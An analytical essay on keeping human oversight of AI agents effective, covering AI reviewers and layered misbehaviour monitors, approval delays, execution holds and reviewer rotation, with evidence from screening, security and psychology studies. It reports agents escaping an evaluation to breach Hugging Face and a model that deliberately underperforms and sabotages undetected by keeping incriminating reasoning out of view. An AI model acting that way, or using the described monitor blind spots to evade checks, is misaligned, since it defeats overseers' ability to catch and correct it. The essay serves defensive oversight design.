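The approval rate of about 99% measures convenience. Trębacz and colleagues compared the AI reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved in March 2026. If some of those users approved requests without reading them, a reviewer that agreed with them would score well while repeating their mistakes. OpenAI therefore tested safety separately, on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections in three categories. The prompt injection figure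 fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious. OpenAI wrote or selected these tests for its own product, and it does not claim that Auto-review guarantees security.

People see almost nothing under this arrangement. If the AI reviewer wrongly approves a request, no person has a chance to refuse it, so the audit rate in the formula is zero unless the organisation adds audits. It can do this without new software, because Codex keeps transcripts of the reviewer's sessions by default. Someone could read 50 randomly chosen approvals each week, along with every denial a user overrode.

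### OpenAI watches its own agents after they act

OpenAI uses a separate system to look for misbehaviour in its own agents, and people see very little of those agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* infers from OpenAI's reporting in March 2026 that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding trajectories, the records of everything an agent did in a session. This share doesn't show how many harmful trajectories the system missed.

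OpenAI has since expanded the system, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response. The first uses activation probes, which are classifiers that need little compute and detect patterns in a model's internal activity. In the second, another model reviews what the agent did. In the third, an investigating agent examines suspicious cases, and in the fourth, some of those cases get a further automated investigation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag also goes to the second layer. Traffic from internal Codex use and from the training of the newest models skips the probes and starts at the second layer.

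A model audits the 5% sample of unflagged activity. This can show OpenAI what the probes miss, but OpenAI needs people or planted cases to find what both the probes and the reviewing model miss. The company also lists audits of current internal traffic and tests on simulated attacks among its methods.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the system pages the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. The teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A tired person is less likely to overrule a good detector under this rule, because the teams pause the activity when they are unsure instead of approving it. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

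A fast alert doesn't guarantee that an agent will be stopped quickly. In September 2026 an agent reached the internet from a training run. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. An organisation that reviews actions afterwards should therefore time the alert, the start of the review and the repair separately, and plan for a surge in flags. Anthropic's staff review 50 flagged transcripts a week. At that rate, clearing 5,000 flags from a single incident would take about two years. People would no doubt work faster in an emergency, but probably not the hundred times faster needed to clear the flags in a week.

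A monitor, however sensitive, can only catch misbehaviour where it is running. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors were not running on that evaluation. When OpenAI later replayed the incident with its new monitoring system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*, no independent validation of this replay has appeared. The test also favoured the new system, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring in response to the same incident.

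The share flagged in the formula should therefore be a share of all harmful requests, including those the monitor never reads. A monitor that reads 80% of harmful requests and flags 90% of those it reads flags 72% of all harmful requests.

### A trial with 105,934 women

Companies have tested their own monitors or paid others to, but none of those tests was a large randomised trial of people using a monitor. Breast screening has such a trial, called MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. Software scored the second group's scans from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.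 The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists using the AI procedure did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the procedure could not have cut reading by much more than half. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results, which also cover the cancers that screening missed.

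| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years. It is the nearest equivalent to a harmful request that went through. The groups differed by about 11 women out of roughly 53,000 in each, which chance could easily explain. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. The data do not support AusDoc's stronger claim that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%".

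The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms, and detecting those would raise sensitivity without helping the patients. Interval cancers are therefore the stricter test. Still, the radiologists did much less reading, and the trial found no sign that they missed more cancers.

Unlike an approval queue that lets low-scoring requests run unseen, the trial sent even the lowest-scoring scans to a radiologist, which in the formula means an audit rate of 100%. The trial supports using a monitor to decide which requests need a second reader, but it doesn't show that low-scoring requests can safely run unseen. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of helping radiologists read them.

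Unlike a tumour, a blocked agent may also adapt by finding another route that the monitor misses, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. A new version of the agent may fail in ways that the old one never did, whereas breast cancers will look much the same next year. Most cancers that screening misses eventually cause symptoms, so researchers could count them over two years. But a company may never find out that an agent copied a password to the wrong place, and would then wrongly count that request as harmless.

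### How weak can the monitor be?

The monitor needs to understand enough of the agent's work to recognise harm. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at telling what the user wanted, but they used GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning. That may be enough to judge an engineer's clean-up command. But a biology plan that relies on misaligned data could look harmless to a weak monitor, as it could to a reviewer without the necessary training. The monitor would then leave the plan out of the queue.

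More technical knowledge would not fix every miss. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

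A monitor's performance also depends on what it is shown. Anthropic shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier. Including those explanations and the results of the agent's commands made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without them, though, it may not be able to tell whether an agent looked up the name of a job before deleting it or made the name up. The Codex reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, and can look up missing facts, though OpenAI says it rarely does. No published test compares the two approaches on the same agent and requests.

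A monitor may also share blind spots with the agent, especially if one company trained both on similar data. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests. Together they would miss 1% if their misses were unrelated, but 10% if they had exactly the same blind spots, because the second monitor would catch nothing that the first had missed. An organisation can measure this overlap by running the same planted cases through both monitors and counting how many both miss.

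Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, can also miss what the agent leaves out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

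OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card as also reporting a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease". A monitor's catch rate can therefore fall when the agent changes, even if the monitor stays the same.

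The number of flags won't necessarily reveal the loss. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and considers Astra the better-aligned model. Other tests in the same document support that view, and it may well be right, but a model that misbehaved just as often and left less evidence would also receive fewer flags. Before an organisation moves to a new agent, it should run its planted cases through the existing monitor again, rewritten in the new agent's style of request and reasoning. If the monitor flags fewer of them than before, the organisation has reason to lower the threshold or replace the monitor, even if the new agent's work receives fewer flags.

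## Make consequential requests wait

A monitor helps only with harm that it detects, but a delay doesn't depend on detection, so an organisation can apply one to every request in its strictest tier, regardless of the monitor's score. However, people use "delay" for three arrangements that work differently.

- A button delay keeps the approve button inactive for a few seconds, which interrupts the habit of clicking through.
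- A thinking period makes reviewers wait, or form their own opinion, before they decide. It works against automation bias.
- An execution hold keeps an approved plan waiting for hours or days, so that other people can object before the agent acts.

Researchers have tested button delays and thinking periods in experiments, though nobody appears to have published a comparable test on people approving AI agents' actions. The evidence on execution holds comes mostly from episodes in finance.

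### Five seconds before the button works

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested button delays on 2,277 people who thought they were being paid to rate online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which showed a fake Windows prompt to install software. About half the participants saw Microsoft named as the publisher, and the rest saw "Miicr0s0ft".

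The dialog had twelve versions. In the one with a delay, pointing at the install option set off a yellow highlight that moved to the publisher's name, and the option stayed inactive for five seconds. Users could always cancel immediately.

In another experiment, 872 people repeatedly answered the same dialog, for two and a half minutes in most versions, with "yes" as the only available answer. Then the text in one field changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early.

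| Dialog | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | Noticed the change after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Static highlight | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Moving highlight | 43% | 70% | not tested |
| Moving highlight and five-second delay | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Retyping the highlighted text | 32% | 60% | 74% |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the fake software almost as often as the real software. The delay halved the fake installations and barely affected the genuine ones. At first the highlights worked nearly as well without a delay, and chance could explain the 11-point difference that adding a delay made to the moving highlight. After repetition, though, the static highlight was no better than the ordinary dialog, while most people who faced a delay still noticed the change. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues never tested a delay without a highlight,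 so we can't tell whether a delay helps on its own.

Longer delays may not be better. In an experiment with a dialog that asked for access to files, increasing the delay from five to ten seconds reduced approvals of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, but it also reduced approvals of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 40 people, but they don't suggest that the longer delay improved people's judgement.

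People can also notice a danger and still go ahead. Of the 30 people who installed the fake software despite the delay, 16 could afterwards pick "Miicr0s0ft" from a list. In pilot tests, people who went ahead despite noticing often said their antivirus software would protect them. A reviewer who trusts the sandbox or the monitor might reason the same way.

A five-second button delay on each of 360 daily requests adds up to only 30 minutes, or six minutes for each of five reviewers. Choosing what to highlight is harder. In this experiment, the publisher's name was already known to matter, but an approval screen for a deletion would have to highlight the folder's path and the last time another team used it, and somebody has to collect that information first. For the few commands that could destroy something valuable, making the reviewer type the folder's name is slower but probably more reliable.

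### Time to think before deciding

A reviewer can read everything on the screen and still accept the agent's view of it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but a quarter of the time it chose the wrong ingredient to replace.

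Two versions of the software showed the advice immediately. Three others were meant to force people to think. One made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, one made them choose an answer before seeing it, and one showed it only if they asked.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
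| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When people were forced to think, the share who got the right answer despite bad AI advice more than tripled. But people with no AI still did far better on the same meals, so forced thinking recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so their study doesn't show whether waiting or deciding first works better.

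Across all the meals, forced thinking did not improve accuracy. The AI was right about three quarters of them, and judging by the averages, accuracy on those fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Harmful requests are much rarer than bad advice was in this experiment. If both effects carried over to 1,000 requests of which five were harmful, reviewers would catch about one more harmful request and make about 50 more mistakes on harmless ones. A thinking period therefore makes sense only for requests that are fairly likely to be harmful or could do great damage.

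The waiting version built on *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019). Buçinca and colleagues thought people would use the wait to form their own answer, then check the AI's explanation against it.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied how long people had to consider an AI's advice after it appeared. Forty-seven participants predicted whether students would pass a course, and each case stayed on the screen for a fixed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed correct advice from the AI. Participants rejected the reversed advice 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They rejected the rest of the advice about 10% of the time however long they had, so the extra time seems to have helped them recognize bad advice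 rather than just reject more of it. The trend only just reached statistical significance.

A second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people, was less encouraging. It tested giving people 25 seconds for cases where the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the others. When the AI had low confidence and was wrong, people with this schedule were right 37.5% of the time, barely more than people whose time the researchers divided evenly or at random (about 36%). Accuracy in these cases rose to 43.8% among people who also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low, but people who worked without the AI were right 61.8% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, at 61% to 62%.

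In both studies, when the AI was wrong, people did best if they had never seen its advice. Extra time seems to undo only part of the harm of showing them a proposal.

### Tell reviewers why they are waiting

People also draw conclusions from the wait itself. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) found that people trust an algorithm's predictions less when they arrive slowly, apparently because they expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes the opposite risk, that people take a slow answer for a better one and trust it too much. An unexplained pause might therefore raise or lower a reviewer's trust regardless of the plan's quality.

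In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, participants who received extra time only on doubtful cases, with no explanation, agreed with the AI's confident advice 84% of the time, compared with 88% among people on the other schedules. The researchers suspect that the long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was.

An approval screen should give the true reason for the delay, for example that the command deletes data that has no backup. It should also give the reviewer something to do during the wait, because a reviewer can easily spend a two-minute countdown reading email. In one of the rare-target experiments, the volunteers may not have begun to look until an enforced wait was over.

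### Ask for reasons before the approval

One useful task for reviewers is to record their own view before they see what the agent recommends. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes this and calls it pre-commitment. At high-stakes moments, the software would also prompt reviewers with questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or "what evidence would change your mind?" For the engineer whose agent is speeding up a nightly data job, the procedure might go as follows.

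1. The screen shows the goal but not the agent's plan.
2. The engineer writes down the steps they would expect, such as rewriting a slow query, and anything they would not accept.
3. The plan appears, and the engineer marks the steps that were not on the list. One of them deletes a folder on a shared server.
4. The engineer writes down what approving that step assumes, which is that no other team needs the folder.
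5. The engineer asks the other teams, and only then decides.

The fourth step is probably the most valuable. "Does this plan look all right?" is hard to answer, but someone can check in a few minutes whether anyone still uses a folder. The answers also leave a record, so after an accident the organisation can see which assumption failed.

An engineer who can't list a single step they would expect probably doesn't know the work well enough to approve the plan, and should pass it to someone who does.

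Mitchell and colleagues propose this in a position paper and have not tested it on people who supervise agents. The nearest evidence is the decide-first version in the meal experiment, which helped only when the advice was bad. Writing reasons could also become as automatic as clicking. After a few weeks, a busy reviewer may type "none" every time or paste in the agent's own explanation. An organisation can test whether requiring reasons still helps by planting harmful plans in the queue, requiring reasons for a random half of them, and comparing the catch rates. It can also read a sample of the answers, since identical wording on twenty different plans suggests that nobody was thinking about them. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that records of reviewers' behaviour are a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

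If each written reason takes three minutes, writing them for 20 plans would add an hour a day. Writing them for all 360 daily requests would take 18 of the team's 30 hours of reviewing time.

### Hold the plan after someone approves it

A delay after the decision can also help. In the experiment with a correction key, many people realised just after answering that they had made a mistake. Even a 30-second hold with a cancel button gives reviewers a chance to correct such mistakes.

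A longer hold gives other people time to look at a request and step in. Passi and Singh point out that agents work quickly and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread before anyone reacts. But the extra time helps only if people can recognise the mistake. The Internet Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents* makes the same point about approval prompts and pause buttons.

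Blockchain projects have used holds like this for years. Many of them run financial services on software that changes only after a public vote by the holders of a digital token. A time lock is code that delays an approved change, and at the lending service Compound the delay is two days. In July 2024 Compound's voters narrowly approved a proposal to put tokens worth about $24 million into an investment product run by the group behind the proposal. Opponents called it an attack on the treasury. During the delay they negotiated with the trader behind the proposal, who agreed to cancel it in return for a different scheme to reward token holders. People still disagree about whether the original plan was theft or only a bad investment, but without the lock the tokens would have moved before the two sides could reach a deal.

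At Beanstalk, another blockchain project, a day's wait failed to prevent a theft. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's funds. Anyone could read it for a day, but nobody stopped it. Then, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed enough money to control the vote, passed the proposal and carried it out. The project lost about $180 million.

Banks use holds more selectively. Since October 2024, British law has let them delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, so that they can contact the customer or the police. A bank starts the hold with a particular suspicion and a way to resolve it, whereas the delay on the Beanstalk proposal relied on somebody becoming suspicious.

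### What a two-day hold costs

The number of plans waiting at any time follows from a simple formula:

plans waiting = plans approved per day × days held

If reviewers approve 20 plans a day and each waits two days, 40 plans are waiting at any time. That number stays at 40, whereas a backlog caused by overload keeps growing. No held plan runs for the first two days after the rule begins, but from then on 20 plans run every day, as before.

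The hold also adds no reviewing work if nobody reads the plans while they wait. At 20 minutes a plan, review still takes 400 minutes a day. If three more people each spend five minutes on every plan during the hold, they add 300 minutes a day. An organisation that sets aside no time for this reading should expect its holds to fail, as Beanstalk's did.

Delays add up when plans depend on each other. An agent that needs five held approvals in a row will wait ten days, so holding the whole plan once is usually better than holding each step. Plans also go out of date. A folder that nobody used on Monday may be in use by Wednesday, so the software should recheck the facts behind the approval just before the plan runs.

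Whether the hold is worthwhile depends on how often it stops a harmful plan. Suppose agents submit 20 plans a day in the strictest tier and 2% are harmful. If reviewers catch 70% of the harmful plans, they let through 0.12 a day, or about one every eight working days. If people who read the plans during the hold catch a third of those, they stop one harmful plan every 25 working days, and in that time the hold delays about 500 plans by two days each. The hold is worthwhile if one harmful plan does more damage than those 500 delays, which may be true of changes to a payment system but is unlikely for edits to a test suite.

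### Does more time help people who don't understand the plan?

Supporters of holds can argue that an AI system far more capable than its reviewers should not act on its ideas immediately. Such a system could produce a plan in minutes that would take people days to understand. If it may act as soon as someone approves the plan, its speed determines how much scrutiny the plan gets. A hold lets people decide that instead, and gives them time to find a specialist, run a test or change their minds.

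Waiting may not help, because a plan nobody understands in an hour may be no clearer in a week. The experiment on predicting students' results gives this objection some support. When the AI was confident and wrong, people working alone for 25 seconds a case were right only 29.8% of the time. Extra time seems to help people use what they already know, and those participants probably didn't know enough for more seconds to matter.

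I think the reply defeats the case for waiting alone, but not the case for using the time to gather evidence.

People can often judge a plan they don't understand by trying it where it can do no harm. A team that doesn't understand an agent's new scheduling program could run it beside the old one for a week and compare the results, or let it control only one server out of fifty. But a flaw that appears only at the end of the month won't show up in a week, and a system that recognised the trial could behave well until it was over.

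If the hold ends and nobody can explain why the plan is safe, or point to a trial that supports it, the plan should not run. Otherwise the plans people understand least would go through because nobody knew what to object to. This rule will block some good ideas, and the pressure to relax it will grow as the refused plans look more valuable.

### What has to happen during the hold

A hold needs a procedure that starts as soon as the reviewer approves the plan.

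1. The software freezes the plan, and any change to it restarts the clock.
2. It notifies the people who would suffer the damage, by name. For a shared folder, these are the teams that have opened it recently.
3. The notice gives the goal, the effects, anything that nobody could undo, and the assumptions that the reviewer wrote down.
4. Any of these people can stop the plan with one click, without having to prove that it is harmful. The owner of the risk tier then settles the objection.
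5. At least one of them has to confirm that they have read the plan. If nobody does, it expires.
6. The organisation sometimes plants a harmful plan among the held ones and counts how often somebody stops it.

An attack on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, shows why the plan has to stay frozen. In May 2023 an attacker told voters that a proposal used the same code as an earlier one, but it contained an extra function that let the attacker replace the code after the vote. The new code gave the attacker enough votes to control the project. An agent's script has the same weakness if it downloads its instructions when it runs, because those instructions can change after reviewers approve the script.

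The number of notices also needs a limit. If every team receives all 20 plans a day, people will soon ignore them, and the objectors will develop the same approval fatigue as the reviewers. A team that is notified only about its own folders might get two or three notices a month.

### Keep urgent exceptions narrow

Some requests can't wait two days. Delaying a security fix leaves the flaw open, so any sensible rule allows exceptions. Attackers and impatient colleagues will both look for those exceptions. Beanstalk normally gave voters about a week, but an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority act after a single day, and the attacker used that rule.

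Suppose a fifth of plans skip the hold because they are marked urgent. If harmful plans are marked urgent as often as others, the hold still covers 80% of them. But they may well be marked urgent more often, because people make more mistakes in a hurry and anyone who expects objections has a reason to avoid the wait. If half the harmful plans skip the hold, it can stop at most half of them, however carefully people read the rest.

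Actions that only stop something, such as pausing an agent or cancelling a password, can go in a separate tier with no hold, so many emergencies won't need an exception. For other requests, a named person outside the team that wants the plan should decide whether it is urgent, and the agent should never make that decision. An exception can shorten the hold instead of removing it. If someone phones the affected teams, two hours may be enough for them to object. If more than a few plans in a hundred need an exception, the standard hold is probably too long or covers too many kinds of request. Cutting a hold from two days to one will stop more harm if people then respect it instead of routinely avoiding it.

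## Change reviewers and add a second one

Even if a request waits two days, its review still depends on the reviewer's attention. Organisations often try to refresh that attention by "rotating" reviewers, which can mean any of four different measures.

- A break gives a reviewer a rest during the shift.
- A change of task gives the reviewer other work for a while.
- A transfer moves the reviewer to another AI system or another team, usually after months.
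- A second reviewer judges the same request as the first.

Researchers have tested some of these measures at large scale in airports and hospitals, and often did not find the benefit they expected.

### Twenty minutes at the X-ray machine

European airport screeners normally stop looking at X-ray images after 20 minutes if the bags arrive without a pause. They then rest or do another job at the checkpoint for ten minutes. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, describe the limit as a precaution without clear evidence behind it. They had screeners inspect images for an hour in a simulation, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and some without breaks. Neither group got worse over the hour. The breaks made screeners less distressed but no better at the task.

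In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) then tested longer sessions at a working airport. For four months, 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The first group averaged 35 minutes per session and found 85.5% of the projected threats, while the second group found 85.7%.

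Detection fell during long sessions only when images came quickly. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), whose study Buser and colleagues summarise, had found the same at another airport. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Under a heavy load, screeners seem to save effort by spending less time on each bag. But in the four-month study, differences between individual screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in detection as time, load and all the other measured conditions combined.

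The people in the long sessions could stop when they liked, so the result may not hold for reviewers who have to work for a fixed hour. They also spent under four seconds per image on average, whereas a careful review of an agent's request may take four minutes. Still, the findings suggest that an organisation should worry less about session length than about how fast requests arrive.

### A million mammograms, read forwards and backwards

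In England, two people read every screening mammogram, usually in batches of about 35. If both start with the same scan and tire as they go, both will be at their worst on the last scans. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a remedy that requires almost no extra resources. In a randomly chosen half of the batches, the second reader read the scans in the opposite order from the first.

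The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women when they used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so using opposite orders is unlikely to have found more than four extra cancers per 10,000 women, fewer than the five the researchers had hoped for.

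The most likely explanation is that the readers were not getting worse. A reader was as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth scan of a batch as in the first. The share of women each reader wanted to recall for more tests did fall, from 6.4% to 4.6% over 40 scans. But a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about longer sessions.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed readers through as many as 200 scans without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. It also counted cancers that doctors found in the three years after screening. As readers worked without a break, the share of cancers they caught did not fall, and they raised fewer false alarms. After a break, they again recalled women more readily. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude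 that experts should choose the length of their own sessions.

Not every study agrees. Norwegian radiologists found about 5% fewer cancers than at their starting rate over their first 100 scans. The English readers also decided when to rest, so they could stop when they felt tired, before making mistakes.

Managers of an approval queue may see the same fall in refusals during the day, but they can't assume it is harmless. If refusals drop from 6% to 4%, they need planted cases to find out whether reviewers have stopped refusing harmless requests or harmful ones.

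Very long shifts look worse than long sessions. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. They made major errors in 2% of their readings from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A much larger study, of 2.9 million examinations, also found more major errors on longer shifts and on busier ones.

### The judges who stopped granting parole before lunch

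The best-known evidence for taking breaks comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who spent about six minutes on each case. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a meal, the figure returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

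That reading holds only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this after interviewing people who took part in the hearings. The boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before a break. Prisoners without lawyers usually went last, and they won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers.

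Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce almost the same graph. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2. Suppose a judge has five minutes left before lunch and avoids starting any case that looks too long. In the simulation, 12% of the cases that deserve a yes would still fit, and 46% of those that deserve a no. Since 36% of all cases deserve a yes, the share among those the judge still hears is

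0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

The longer cases move to the start of the next session and raise the share of approvals there. This explanation assumes that judges can guess roughly how long a case will take. Glöckner found that without this assumption the artefact was much smaller, a drop of roughly 15%, caused by how the original analysis discarded the last cases of each session. The judges may well have tired a little, but we can't tell how much from the fall from 65% to nearly zero.

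A stricter test found no evidence that fatigue changed nurses' decisions. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) fixed their predictions and methods before the main analysis. They compared Swedish telephone nurses near the end of a shift with colleagues who had just started, and nurses before and after breaks. They predicted that tired nurses would fall back on their usual rating more often and rate calls as more urgent. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. They did not check whether the ratings were right, so tired nurses could still have made more mistakes of other kinds.

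Even if the parole effect were real, it would probably push reviewers in an approval queue towards approving, not refusing. Refusing parole is the easy choice for a judge because it leaves things as they are. Someone supervising an agent finds it easier to approve, because that lets the work continue.

### Breaks that cost nothing

If reviewers have nothing else to do, the European rule would mean ten minutes of rest after every 20 minutes of work, cutting each reviewer's 360 minutes a day to 240. A team of five would lose 600 minutes a day, enough for 150 careful reviews. The studies of screeners and radiologists give little reason to lose that much time unless the queue moves very fast.

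An eight-hour day with 360 minutes of reviewing leaves 120 minutes for other work. If the organisation spreads those minutes evenly through the day, each hour has 45 minutes of reviewing and 15 of other work, and nobody reviews less than before. Reviewers should be able to move this break from reviewing, since the English readers and the airport screeners both did well when they chose for themselves.

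What reviewers do during a break probably matters, though the airport study can't show how much, because its screeners sometimes rested and sometimes changed jobs. Approving another agent's requests through the same dialogue box is hardly a change. Investigating an incident, or doing some of the work the agents normally do, requires a different kind of attention and maintains the skills reviewers need to judge a plan. Reviewers should switch between requests, since someone who returns to a half-read forty-step plan has to start again. If each reviewer loses five minutes this way four times a day, the team loses 100 minutes, enough time for 25 careful reviews.

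### Move the reviewer to another agent

Someone who has watched an agent do good work for months may stop checking it. A new reviewer doesn't have that trust yet, and may ask why the agent needs to write to the production database, even if the previous reviewer approved it two hundred times. But the new reviewer also doesn't know that the finance team keeps its only copy of a report in a folder called "temp".

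Company auditors face the same trade-off. American law requires an audit's lead partner to hand over after five years, while the European Union generally requires listed companies to change the whole audit firm after ten. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, compared American companies that regulators had cited for fraud with similar companies. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's tenure, and they found no sign that it became more likely with long tenure.

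This suggests that knowing the client helps auditors, but the evidence has limits. Troubled companies may change auditors more often, in which case the new auditors inherited the fraud. Rotation is also partly a remedy for auditors' dependence on fees from the companies they check. A reviewer isn't paid by the agent, but may report to the manager who wants the agent's work finished. Moving the reviewer to an independent team removes pressure from that manager while keeping the reviewer on a familiar system.

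How often to change reviewers depends on how fast they learn and how fast they grow careless. As an invented example, suppose a new reviewer catches 50% of harmful requests in the first month and 75% in the second, after which the rate falls by two percentage points a month as the reviewer's trust grows.

| Time on one agent | Catch rate in the last month | Average over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
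| 1 month | 50% | 50% |
| 3 months | 73% | 66% |
| 5 months | 69% | 67.6% |
| 6 months | 67% | 67.5% |
| 12 months | 55% | 63.8% |

The best time to move a reviewer is after five months. In the sixth month, the reviewer's rate drops below their average so far, and a replacement would do better over a full turn. Moving reviewers monthly would be the worst choice in the table, because every reviewer would be a beginner. If reviewers keep improving and never become careless, transfers only do harm.

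An organisation can draw this curve from planted cases if it pools the whole team's results and groups them by how long each reviewer had worked with the agent. It should move one reviewer at a time, so that the newcomer can ask the other four about the folder called "temp".

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of harmful requests, and a request runs only if both approve it. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a harmful request 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%.

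Now suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's answer half the time. In that half, the pair does no better than one person, so the combined catch rate is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 91% = 80.5%

Like two monitors, two reviewers who never see each other's answers can still share blind spots. Suppose each catches 70% of harmful requests, and a fifth of those requests are ones neither can recognise. Each then catches 87.5% of the rest, and together they catch 0.8 × (1 − 0.125²), or about 79%, of all harmful requests. Shared blind spots can therefore lower the catch rate as much as copying can, and hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer doesn't prevent this.

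| Two reviewers who each catch 70% | Caught together |
|---|---|
| Their misses are unrelated | 91% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 80.5% |
| Neither can recognise one harmful request in five | 79% |
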